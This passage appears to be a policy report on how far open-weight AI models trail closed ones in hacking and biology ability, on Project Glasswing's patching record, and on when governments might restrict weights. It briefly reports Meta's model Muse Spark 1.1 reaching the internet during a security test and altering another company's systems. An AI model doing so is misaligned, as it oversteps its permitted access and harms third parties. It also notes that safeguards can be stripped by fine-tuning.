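| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
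| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI's 32-step network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | The closed frontier of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Three new AISI networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

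How close GLM-5.3 appears to be to closed models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although the two may not have run the test in the same way. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines results from several tests and finds a lag of more than half a year.

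General ability is a poor guide to hacking ability. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months, less than Barry's figure for hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 points on a composite index of economically useful tasks, three behind Claude Opus 5. Yet GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. A developer that checks only whether its model is ahead on general tests could easily miss a jump in hacking ability.

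The most important result came in December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's October model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones. No open model had reached this level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same, while the ability available to anyone had risen.

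Moonshot had removed some hacking skill from this version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model might have done better without the cuts, but it still at least matched a leading closed model from June.

DeepSeek's models are also close to the frontier on some tests. In an experiment by Vals, a company that evaluates AI, DeepSeek did only slightly worse than OpenAI's restricted Daybreak at breaking into computer networks, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026).

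There is less public evidence on Alibaba's Qwen models and American open models, which have not had comparable government tests in 2026. The American models are probably further from the levels at which closed developers added safeguards. Thinking Machines' Inkling trailed GLM-5.2 on general computer tasks, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States lacked an open-weight competitor to the Chinese models on price and performance. The committee was advocating support for American models, but its finding is consistent with the test results.

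### Biology

There is no equivalent of AISI's hacking study for biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, and in more detail, than US models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test is evidence about the model's safeguards, not its ability.

The most direct comparison is from SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, The Next Web reports. Before GPT-5.5 was released, SecureBio tested it on 322 questions about practical virology, such as why a laboratory experiment had failed. It scored 52%, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every human expert who took the test.

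Comparisons of general ability also provide indirect evidence. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's general ability similar to GPT-5.2's, a December 2025 model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. On a test of expert-level scientific reasoning, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, against 79.0% for GPT-5.5. If biological knowledge improves roughly in step with general ability, the open models of late 2026 are well ahead of Claude Opus 4 in biology, which was by then a year and a half old.

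The assumption could fail, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 show that models with equal general ability can differ greatly in hacking ability, and a developer that filters its training data could widen the difference in biology. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, predicts that data shortages will widen the gap between open and proprietary systems in biology. A company can train on its own laboratory results, which open developers can't download.

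*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, raised similar doubts about earlier models. It sorted models into green, yellow and red zones, and could not rule out that most of those it tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It called for more detailed study.

Even a precise comparison of test scores would not show how much the models help a real novice. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a trial in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from AI when novices did the laboratory work themselves. Both trials used leading models from 2025 or earlier, so neither shows how much a 2026 open model would help.

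### Why the lag is not a forecast

AISI measures a lag by finding the closed model that first scored about as well as an open model and counting the months between their releases. The result for GLM-5.2 therefore describes how long open developers took to match the closed models of February. AISI warns that this result does not predict whether they would match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

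By a rough calculation, a projection from the old trend could have been several months too late. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April, closed models on the old trend would have reached its level in about November 2026, and open models trailing that trend by four to seven months would have reached it between March and June 2027. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with the newer Mythos 5 by November 2026. Simply adding four to seven months to April would have given a closer estimate, but in July there was no good reason to expect the old lag to hold after such a jump.

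The next jump could take longer to match if it depends on private data or on more computing power than open developers can get. It could also take less time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training added at the end. Moonshot did not have to build a new model from scratch, and it launched K3.1 Pro only about three months after K3.

The July test of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI measured the model as released, well below the level it could reach with further training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, the extra training more than doubled the score, even with the cuts. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 had the same starting point, although very few groups have Moonshot's skill and computing power.

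More modest effort can also raise a model's measured performance. AISI made no special attempt to get the best performance out of the open models in its July study and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals in place, though an attacker could remove them.

For some attackers, the lag is shorter than these tests suggest. The institutes switched off the US models' server-side filters, which ordinary customers can't do. An attacker blocked by those filters may already get more help from an open model than from a better closed one.

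### Which levels open models have reached

Open models have passed GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to which OpenAI applied its High safeguards for hacking. GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's narrow tasks in June, and stronger open models have followed. It is less certain whether any of them meets OpenAI's written definition of High, because that definition includes attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI had not established that GPT-5.3-Codex could carry them out.

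Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably also reached the level of hacking ability at which Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. AISI compared it with Mythos 5, not the Preview, but describes Mythos 5 as representing the closed frontier two months after the Preview. Anyone could download a comparable model about seven months after Anthropic judged this level too risky for general access. Open models have not caught up with the best closed models of late 2026.

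Open models may well have passed the biological risk levels at which Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025. General test scores and SaferAI's result both suggest this, but no public test has measured whether an open model gives novices the kind of help those levels describe. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they could not rule out such help from their own models, and nobody can rule it out for the leading open models either. There is no public evidence that an open model has reached Anthropic's higher level, at which a model could help expert teams create far worse weapons than those already known.

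## How well prepared must society be before a capable model is released?

If the limit for release depends partly on how ready defenders are, as Thinking Machines Lab proposes, a developer could reasonably withhold a model this year and publish the same weights next year. A model that can break into a common type of server, for example, is much less dangerous once the servers' owners have fixed the flaw it exploits.

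### Adaptation and the time available for it

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm society can expect from an AI capability, given how far it has spread. They describe harm as a chain: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Withholding weights slows the spread. Adaptation acts on the later links. For terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid, their examples include:

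- avoidance, which makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, such as international agreements to track and prosecute attackers;
- defence, which makes an attempt more likely to fail, such as using AI to find and patch flaws first;
- remedy, which limits the damage from a successful attack, such as backup power for hospitals and practised plans for restarting the grid.

Some argue that societal adaptation could make it possible to publish models that would otherwise do too much harm. But adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking, for example, after its dangers were widely understood.

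In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability appearing in the most advanced models and its becoming widely available. During that period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI likewise treats the lag of open models behind closed ones as preparation time for defenders.

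Toner thinks the buffer always ends, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability keeps falling. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability scarce permanently would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly, and were enforceable at all partly because the weapons need enriched uranium. Model weights are files, and copying them requires no comparable material.

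Toner argues that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and that researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation starts earlier. She warns that the buffer may still be too short, particularly if several dangers arrive together or a new technique suddenly makes already public models better at hacking. She limits the argument to misuse because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but no experience of controlling machines more capable than themselves.

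### A defender-first window, step by step

A developer can use part of the buffer for a defender-first window:

1. The developer chooses the recipients. The most useful ones protect many other people, such as companies that make operating systems, maintainers of widely used free software, and operators of power and water systems. They also have to keep the model secure, because a leak would end the window.
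2. The recipients use the model to search their own systems for flaws.
3. They check that each flaw is real, then write and test a fix.
4. They release the fix, and users install it. Nobody is safer until this happens.
5. The developer publishes the weights.

Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends tying the last step to milestones: tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source components that other software relies on, and support for organisations that could not deploy fixes alone.

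He also calculates the chance that a recipient has working protection before either an adversary gets a substitute or the developer publishes. Suppose recipients deploy protection at a rate of μ per year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λS, and the window lasts τ years. The chance that protection arrives around time *t* is proportional to μe^(−μ*t*), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−λS*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

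μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders win the race if the developer never publishes. The rest of the formula reduces that chance when the window is short.

| Case | μ | λS | Window | Chance of protection in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's example of slow defenders | 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |
| Window twice as long | 0.5 | 4 | 2 years | 11% |
| Defenders twice as fast | 1 | 4 | 1 year | 20% |
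| Adversaries half as fast | 0.5 | 2 | 1 year | 18% |
| Commey's baseline rates | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% |
| Baseline rates, short window | 2.5 | 0.95 | 2 weeks | 9% |

In the first case, defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. Defenders would succeed only one time in nine even with an unlimited window, so extending it would help little. The developer would do better to help defenders deploy faster. In the last row, the rates favour defenders, but a window as short as Z.ai's delay to GLM-5.3 gives them hardly any time to use their advantage.

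The formula covers one typical recipient. If recipients run half of the systems that matter and each recipient has a 70% chance of being protected in time, only 35% of those systems will be protected in time, on average. Commey also leaves out patches that do not work and recipients who leak the model.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

The largest attempt to give defenders a head start is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix flaws before it made similar models generally available and before rivals or attackers had them. The project was not preparation for an open-weight release.

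About 50 organisations received Mythos Preview at first. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

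Outsiders can't see most of what partners fixed, but they can track fixes to the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. Coopersmith (2026) posted the early counts of reports and patches to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later counts.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
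| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

By November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known fix. Outside security firms had confirmed thousands more that Anthropic had not yet had the capacity to report. In the same week, Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI later found comparable to Mythos 5. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

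The 12% figure makes maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports were only weeks old. It is fairer to count only the 1,596 flaws reported by May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, only 39% of them would have been fixed after more than five months. In Commey's formula, that gives a μ of at most about 1.1, less than half his baseline, before counting the time users take to install the fixes. The true μ could be somewhat higher because of false alarms and unannounced fixes. If adversaries needed seven months on average to find a substitute, a μ of 1.1 would give defenders about a 40% chance of being first, however long the window.

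#### How much of the criticism holds

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the count of 629 includes every released fix Anthropic knows of, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of protection. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post by advertising its products.

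VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, since Anthropic usually keeps the details secret until there is a patch or a deadline passes. The rise in duplicate findings, from 2 to over 1,600 in two months, is more worrying. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. An attacker could also find it during that wait.

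The main obstacle was human work. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Górny (2026), a software packager, describes the wider flood of reports in *The next circle of security hell* and explains that even after discarding the junk, someone has to judge how serious each flaw is and whether a proposed fix breaks something else. By contrast, business customers used a weaker public Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

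In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It has since put more money and staff into fixing flaws, and Glasswing's results suggest this is the right priority.

### Who gains from wider access?

The preparation needed differs between hacking and biology because a software fix can be copied. Mozilla can write a patch once and send it to every Firefox user within weeks. But a patch may stall at several points. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers have added to a project's working code but not to the versions people use. Industrial equipment is even harder to protect. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of such systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

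Delays in installing security patches are also becoming more dangerous. A public patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn that information into working attacks. Someone who installs a patch a month late may therefore be less safe during that month than before the patch was released.

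The companies behind July's open-weight letter think broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's Glasswing offers some support for this view, because it reached about 200 organisations, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. The break-in at Hugging Face is more direct evidence, because an open model analysed the attack after hosted models had refused to.

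Neither example shows that defenders gain more than attackers. A better tool for finding flaws may only lengthen the queue for volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle. Hugging Face itself advised keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready on one's own machines. Commey points out that this model need not be a published one. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another compromise, in which security products run the model in the background and give users only a patch or an alert. This spreads much of the defensive benefit without publishing the weights, though the user still depends on the provider.

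Amodei fears that attackers will have the advantage in biology. Anthropic's July statement cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, to show how long a defence takes. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. But a virus can spread around the world in weeks, and distributing the vaccines took much longer than authorising them.

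The evidence for the other half of his argument, that attacks will become easy, is weaker. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 2025 models gave novices no clear benefit in the laboratory. Vaccines are also only one defence. Toner lists several that people can prepare without knowing which pathogen is coming, including stocks of protective equipment, wider disease monitoring, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Defenders do not need the dangerous model for most of these, which weakens the case for publishing it to help them and means governments can begin preparing before anyone has built it.

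### What readiness would look like in numbers

Toner and Bernardi and colleagues suggest defences without setting levels for them, and Toner stresses that she is not an expert in either field. Their proposals, together with Glasswing's experience, point to six indicators:

| Area | Indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Time from reporting a serious flaw to releasing a fix | An average over fixed flaws ignores those nobody has fixed |
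| Hacking | Share of affected systems running the fix | Companies may not know what software they have |
| Hacking | Share of essential software whose maintainers have the staff to handle reports | Funding does not guarantee fixes |
| Biology | Share of DNA-synthesis orders that suppliers screen | An attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen |
| Biology | Time to detect an unusual outbreak | Early warning helps only if someone can act on it |
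| Biology | Time to make and distribute enough vaccine, and stocks of protective equipment until then | Drills may be easier than a real pandemic |

Anthropic's May figure for patching time shows the problem in the first row. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported by then. An average that leaves out the other 455 will be too low. The median time for all reported flaws, including the unfixed ones, would be a better measure.

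DNA screening should aim to cover nearly all the suppliers an attacker could use. Even if suppliers screen 95% of orders, an attacker will look for those that fill the other 5% without screening.

Before releasing a model, a developer could also measure readiness by running it on an agreed list of essential software and counting the serious flaws it finds that still lack an installed fix. This would base the measurement on the specific model being released, though it would miss flaws that people find only after improving the model.

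### Who would certify it?

A developer should not certify alone that society is ready, because it has a commercial stake in the answer. In June, Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust results it would not release in detail.

Anthropic's ledger partly addresses his point. For each flaw it reports or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a short string computed from the details. Outsiders can compare the hash with the full report once it becomes public. This makes it hard to change a finding afterwards, but it doesn't show that the flaw was serious or that anyone installed a fix.

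For hacking, a public body that receives reports from several developers could do better. One candidate is Gold Eagle, a public-private clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026. It checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly those people fix the flaws. European rules that took effect on 11 September require vulnerability reporting (The Next Web, 2026), which could provide more data. The biological indicators would need public health agencies, and probably several countries, because an outbreak would spread beyond the country that had prepared for it.

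### A condition that nobody can meet

Model weights would never be published if maintainers first had to fix every known software flaw. Between May and November, Anthropic's list of possible open-source flaws grew by 14,947, while its count of patches grew by 532. People keep writing new software, and each new model finds flaws that its predecessor missed, so a reviewer who wants to delay a release can always cite a hospital that is still unprotected.

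The developer and the certifier should agree on the readiness indicators and their required levels before the preparation window opens, and judge readiness against the model in question rather than later models. The work also needs funding, because a release condition that depends on unpaid volunteers fixing thousands of flaws is close to a permanent ban.

For hacking, it also makes sense to set a final date for withholding the weights. Defenders will lose the extra time anyway when another developer publishes a comparable model, and a deadline gives them a reason to hurry. On that date, the developer should publish the weights unless a reviewer can show that more time would let defenders finish specific protections before a comparable model is released.

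An automatic release date would be much harder to justify for a model that gave real help with a pandemic weapon. If vaccine capacity were still years behind when the date arrived, publishing the weights would expose people to a danger they could not defend against. The developer should keep withholding the weights while governments build that capacity, and offer the model's other abilities through hosted access or a version without the dangerous knowledge.

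## How would a government know when to restrict open weights?

In July 2024 the US government considered restricting open weights and decided to watch for danger signs instead. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had studied the question on President Biden's orders. It found too little evidence of marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. NTIA's *Recommendations* set out how officials could tell when the evidence had become sufficient.

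### NTIA's monitoring cycle

NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence about open models, compare it with thresholds, and act if a model crossed one. For each risk, including unlikely ones, officials would keep at least one leading indicator, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses.

In a hypothetical entry for hacking, the risk is an open model that can take over a company's network without human help. The indicator is how often the best closed model completes a simulated attack, and the threshold is half of its attempts. In response, the government might first fund patching, then require tests for open models and, as a last resort, ban publishing the weights of models with this ability.

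The indicator in this example measures closed models because open ones tend to catch up with them. NTIA called the time this takes the "policymaking runway", which officials use to write rules. Toner calls the same interval an adaptation buffer. NTIA warned that a capability may be impossible to remove once it appears in open weights, so restrictions work best before then.

NTIA thought restrictions on weights would need significant evidence, and that measures elsewhere would often work better, such as controls on physical materials. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. Some of that capacity now exists:

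| What NTIA recommended | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test leading closed models as an early warning | Built, but voluntary |
| Measure how far open models trail closed ones | Built, most thoroughly for hacking |
| Decide which models need tests before their weights are published | Not built for open models |
| Set a threshold and possible responses for each risk | A classified threshold for hacking, and no published list |
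| Keep the ability to restrict weights | No dedicated procedure for open weights |

Politics explains some of the gaps. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for requiring developers to report their safety tests. His *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 explicitly supported open-weight models. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and treated widespread use of American open models as a strategic advantage. But it also told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate leading models for national security risks and to assess Chinese models. The plan therefore kept much of NTIA's first step but included little about which findings would lead to a restriction.

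### What the testing centres see before release

Developers voluntarily give unreleased models to CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI models for pre-release testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes compulsory review. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026. The two centres jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in late 2024.

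Nearly all of this early access is to closed models. That suits NTIA's method, which uses closed models as an early warning, but it gives officials much less information about a particular set of weights that someone is about to publish.

### The 2026 review programme

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created something closer to NTIA's second step. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, describes a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and setting the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The order rules out compulsory licensing. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the National Security Agency decides when a model has reached the threshold.

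The administration finished the framework's details in early August but did not publish them, so outsiders know them only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either condition. The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

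On 4 August, officials told companies that they were considering an extension to open weights, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the covered models among the unknowns. No public confirmation had followed by early December.

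#### The case for leaving open models out

A voluntary programme can't do much about the strongest open models, because they are Chinese. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Including open weights in the programme would in practice delay only American developers, who are behind their Chinese competitors and whom the administration wants to help. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, endorsed American open models the same week, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

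Lambert worries that a review would turn into a ban (*6 months to live for open models*, 2026). He expects officials to block or indefinitely delay any open model well above the level of GLM-5.2, and to raise that limit more slowly than the limit for closed models, whose developers lobby better. If China still allowed the banned models, attackers could use them anyway. This is a strong objection to an American ban, but a weaker one to a test whose result the government only publishes.

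NTIA's reasoning also suggests that if closed models can do now what open models will be able to do a few months later, the programme already collects the most useful early warning without involving open developers.

#### The case for including them

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the reported rules, deciding to publish them would exempt that version from the government's risk review, even though a fault found after publication would be harder to correct.

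MacCarthy also answers the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is his weakest point, because the host of a closed model can still watch for misuse and close accounts. A better answer is that reviewers should test the weights after harmful fine-tuning, so that the result doesn't depend on the safeguards.

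The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a file. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and US law reaches both. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly concludes that controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls would probably stop many amateurs but few states. Stopping amateurs is still valuable because they are the group that withholding delays most.

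On balance, the exclusion is hard to defend for an American model near the frontier. The programme allows up to 30 days to examine closed models, which their developers could later switch off, but no time to examine open models, which nobody can recall. The exclusion makes sense for weaker open models, because a review would delay a small developer by a month and probably find nothing new. A capability threshold would separate the two cases, and Lambert reports that Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer, asked for exemptions on that basis.

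### Triggers already written into law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do harm on a large scale across the EU, if its training compute exceeded 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

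Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but lose that exemption if their model poses systemic risk. They must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties also apply to foreign developers that put their models on the EU market. None of the duties forbids publishing weights, though what regulators may do if a developer ignores them is a separate question.

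A rough formula shows which models the trigger catches. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

| Open model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

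Llama is well over the training compute threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, used only a third of the threshold amount. A model with 49 billion active parameters, like V4 Pro, would cross it at about 34 trillion training tokens. Efficiency gains also let more capable models stay under the threshold each year. NTIA had warned about this, citing Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which beat Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks. It wanted compute thresholds used only as a first filter.

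The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Developers that sign its safety chapter define levels of risk for their models, mostly in terms of capabilities, and state which levels they will accept. Their safeguards must be robust enough against attacks, such as fine-tuning, given how they release the model. They also send the Commission a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. These commitments come fairly close to requiring a worst-case fine-tuning test for open weights. But the developer still decides what risk is acceptable, and signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

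The American law that came closest to a trigger for restricting weights was a Commerce Department rule, issued in January 2025, that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule's broad exemption for published weights, which left most open development outside the controls. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a customer in many countries, but not to publish them online.

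The department had judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model. Like DeepSeek's tiers, it would therefore have loosened as open models improved. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

### Would the warning come before the weights?

Government tests of open models have mostly come too late to inform a decision about publishing them:

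| Open model | Weights public | Government test published |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | July 2026 (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | July 2026 (AISI and CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | Late July 2026 | 23 July 2026, before the weights (AISI and CAISI) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | December 2026 (AISI) |

Kimi K3 was the exception because Moonshot hosted it before publishing the weights, but the results still left only four days to act. No government could hold a consultation, settle the legal questions and write a rule in that time. Officials who wait for the open model itself to show a dangerous ability will nearly always be too late.

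Starting from closed models gives them months. The events after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview show roughly how fast the US government can move:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on model reviews | 56 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department applies export controls to Mythos and Fable | 66 |
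| 3 August | White House confirms that the tests are final | 118 |
| 4 November | Moonshot's deadline for the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

The government took just under four months to set up its programme, and a comparable open model arrived about three months after that, so in this case the government had enough time. The programme had no effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro because it didn't cover open models or Chinese developers.

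Next time the margin could be smaller. Suppose the runway is equally likely to be any length from four to seven months, the range AISI found in July. A government that needs five months to act would then have a two in three chance of being in time, or one in three if it started a month late. Officials can save most of that time by agreeing on thresholds and responses in advance, as NTIA proposed. If they act early, they will sometimes prepare for an open model that doesn't arrive, so the first responses should be cheap, such as funding patches or requiring tests.

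The fastest action in 2026 used existing powers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how export controls in June took Anthropic's models off public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, then received clearance for a broad launch 12 days after that. Both companies are American and could switch access on and off. The think tank accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but objects that this administration did so in secret and without clear authority from Congress.

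A government might classify a hacking test because developers could train for it and attackers could learn from it. But secrecy is a particular problem for open weights, because a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't make sure its model stays below it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials applied it evenly. The government could publish the threshold in general terms, along with what happens when a model crosses it, and keep the individual tasks secret.

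### What can a government learn about a foreign model?

Officials in Washington or London can't inspect an unreleased Chinese model unless its developer agrees. If there is a hosted version, they can use it like any customer, but Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests AISI and CAISI could run on Kimi K3. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's November report, Chinese models' behaviour and security can also differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

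Developers' own disclosures help a little. DeepSeek's policy requires separate approvals for hosted service and open weights, which makes a gap between the two releases more likely, but it sets no minimum length for that gap. The EU may learn of a model earlier, because its guidelines call for developers to estimate their training compute before the main training run. A company planning to sell in Europe should therefore notify the Commission before the model exists. That notification would reveal the model's size but little about its dangers.

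A government can also estimate what an open model's next version might be able to do by further training the current one. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. AISI or CAISI could have downloaded Kimi K3 in July and trained it for hacking, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would have needed a lot of computing power and would probably have fallen short of what Moonshot achieved. Even so, a lower bound in September would have been more useful than an accurate result in December. This method needs no cooperation from the developer and works for every open model that builds on an earlier one.

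For a model with no public predecessor, officials depend on an agreement to test it before its weights are published. MacCarthy thinks the US could give Chinese developers a reason to take part by making safety testing a condition of access to its market. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the US first needs strong open models of its own, because a proposal that restricted only Chinese companies would look like an attempt to hold them back. A modest first agreement could require every developer near the frontier to host its model for 30 days before publishing the weights, and to let both governments test it. Moonshot came fairly close to this by hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, but AISI's results came only after the release.

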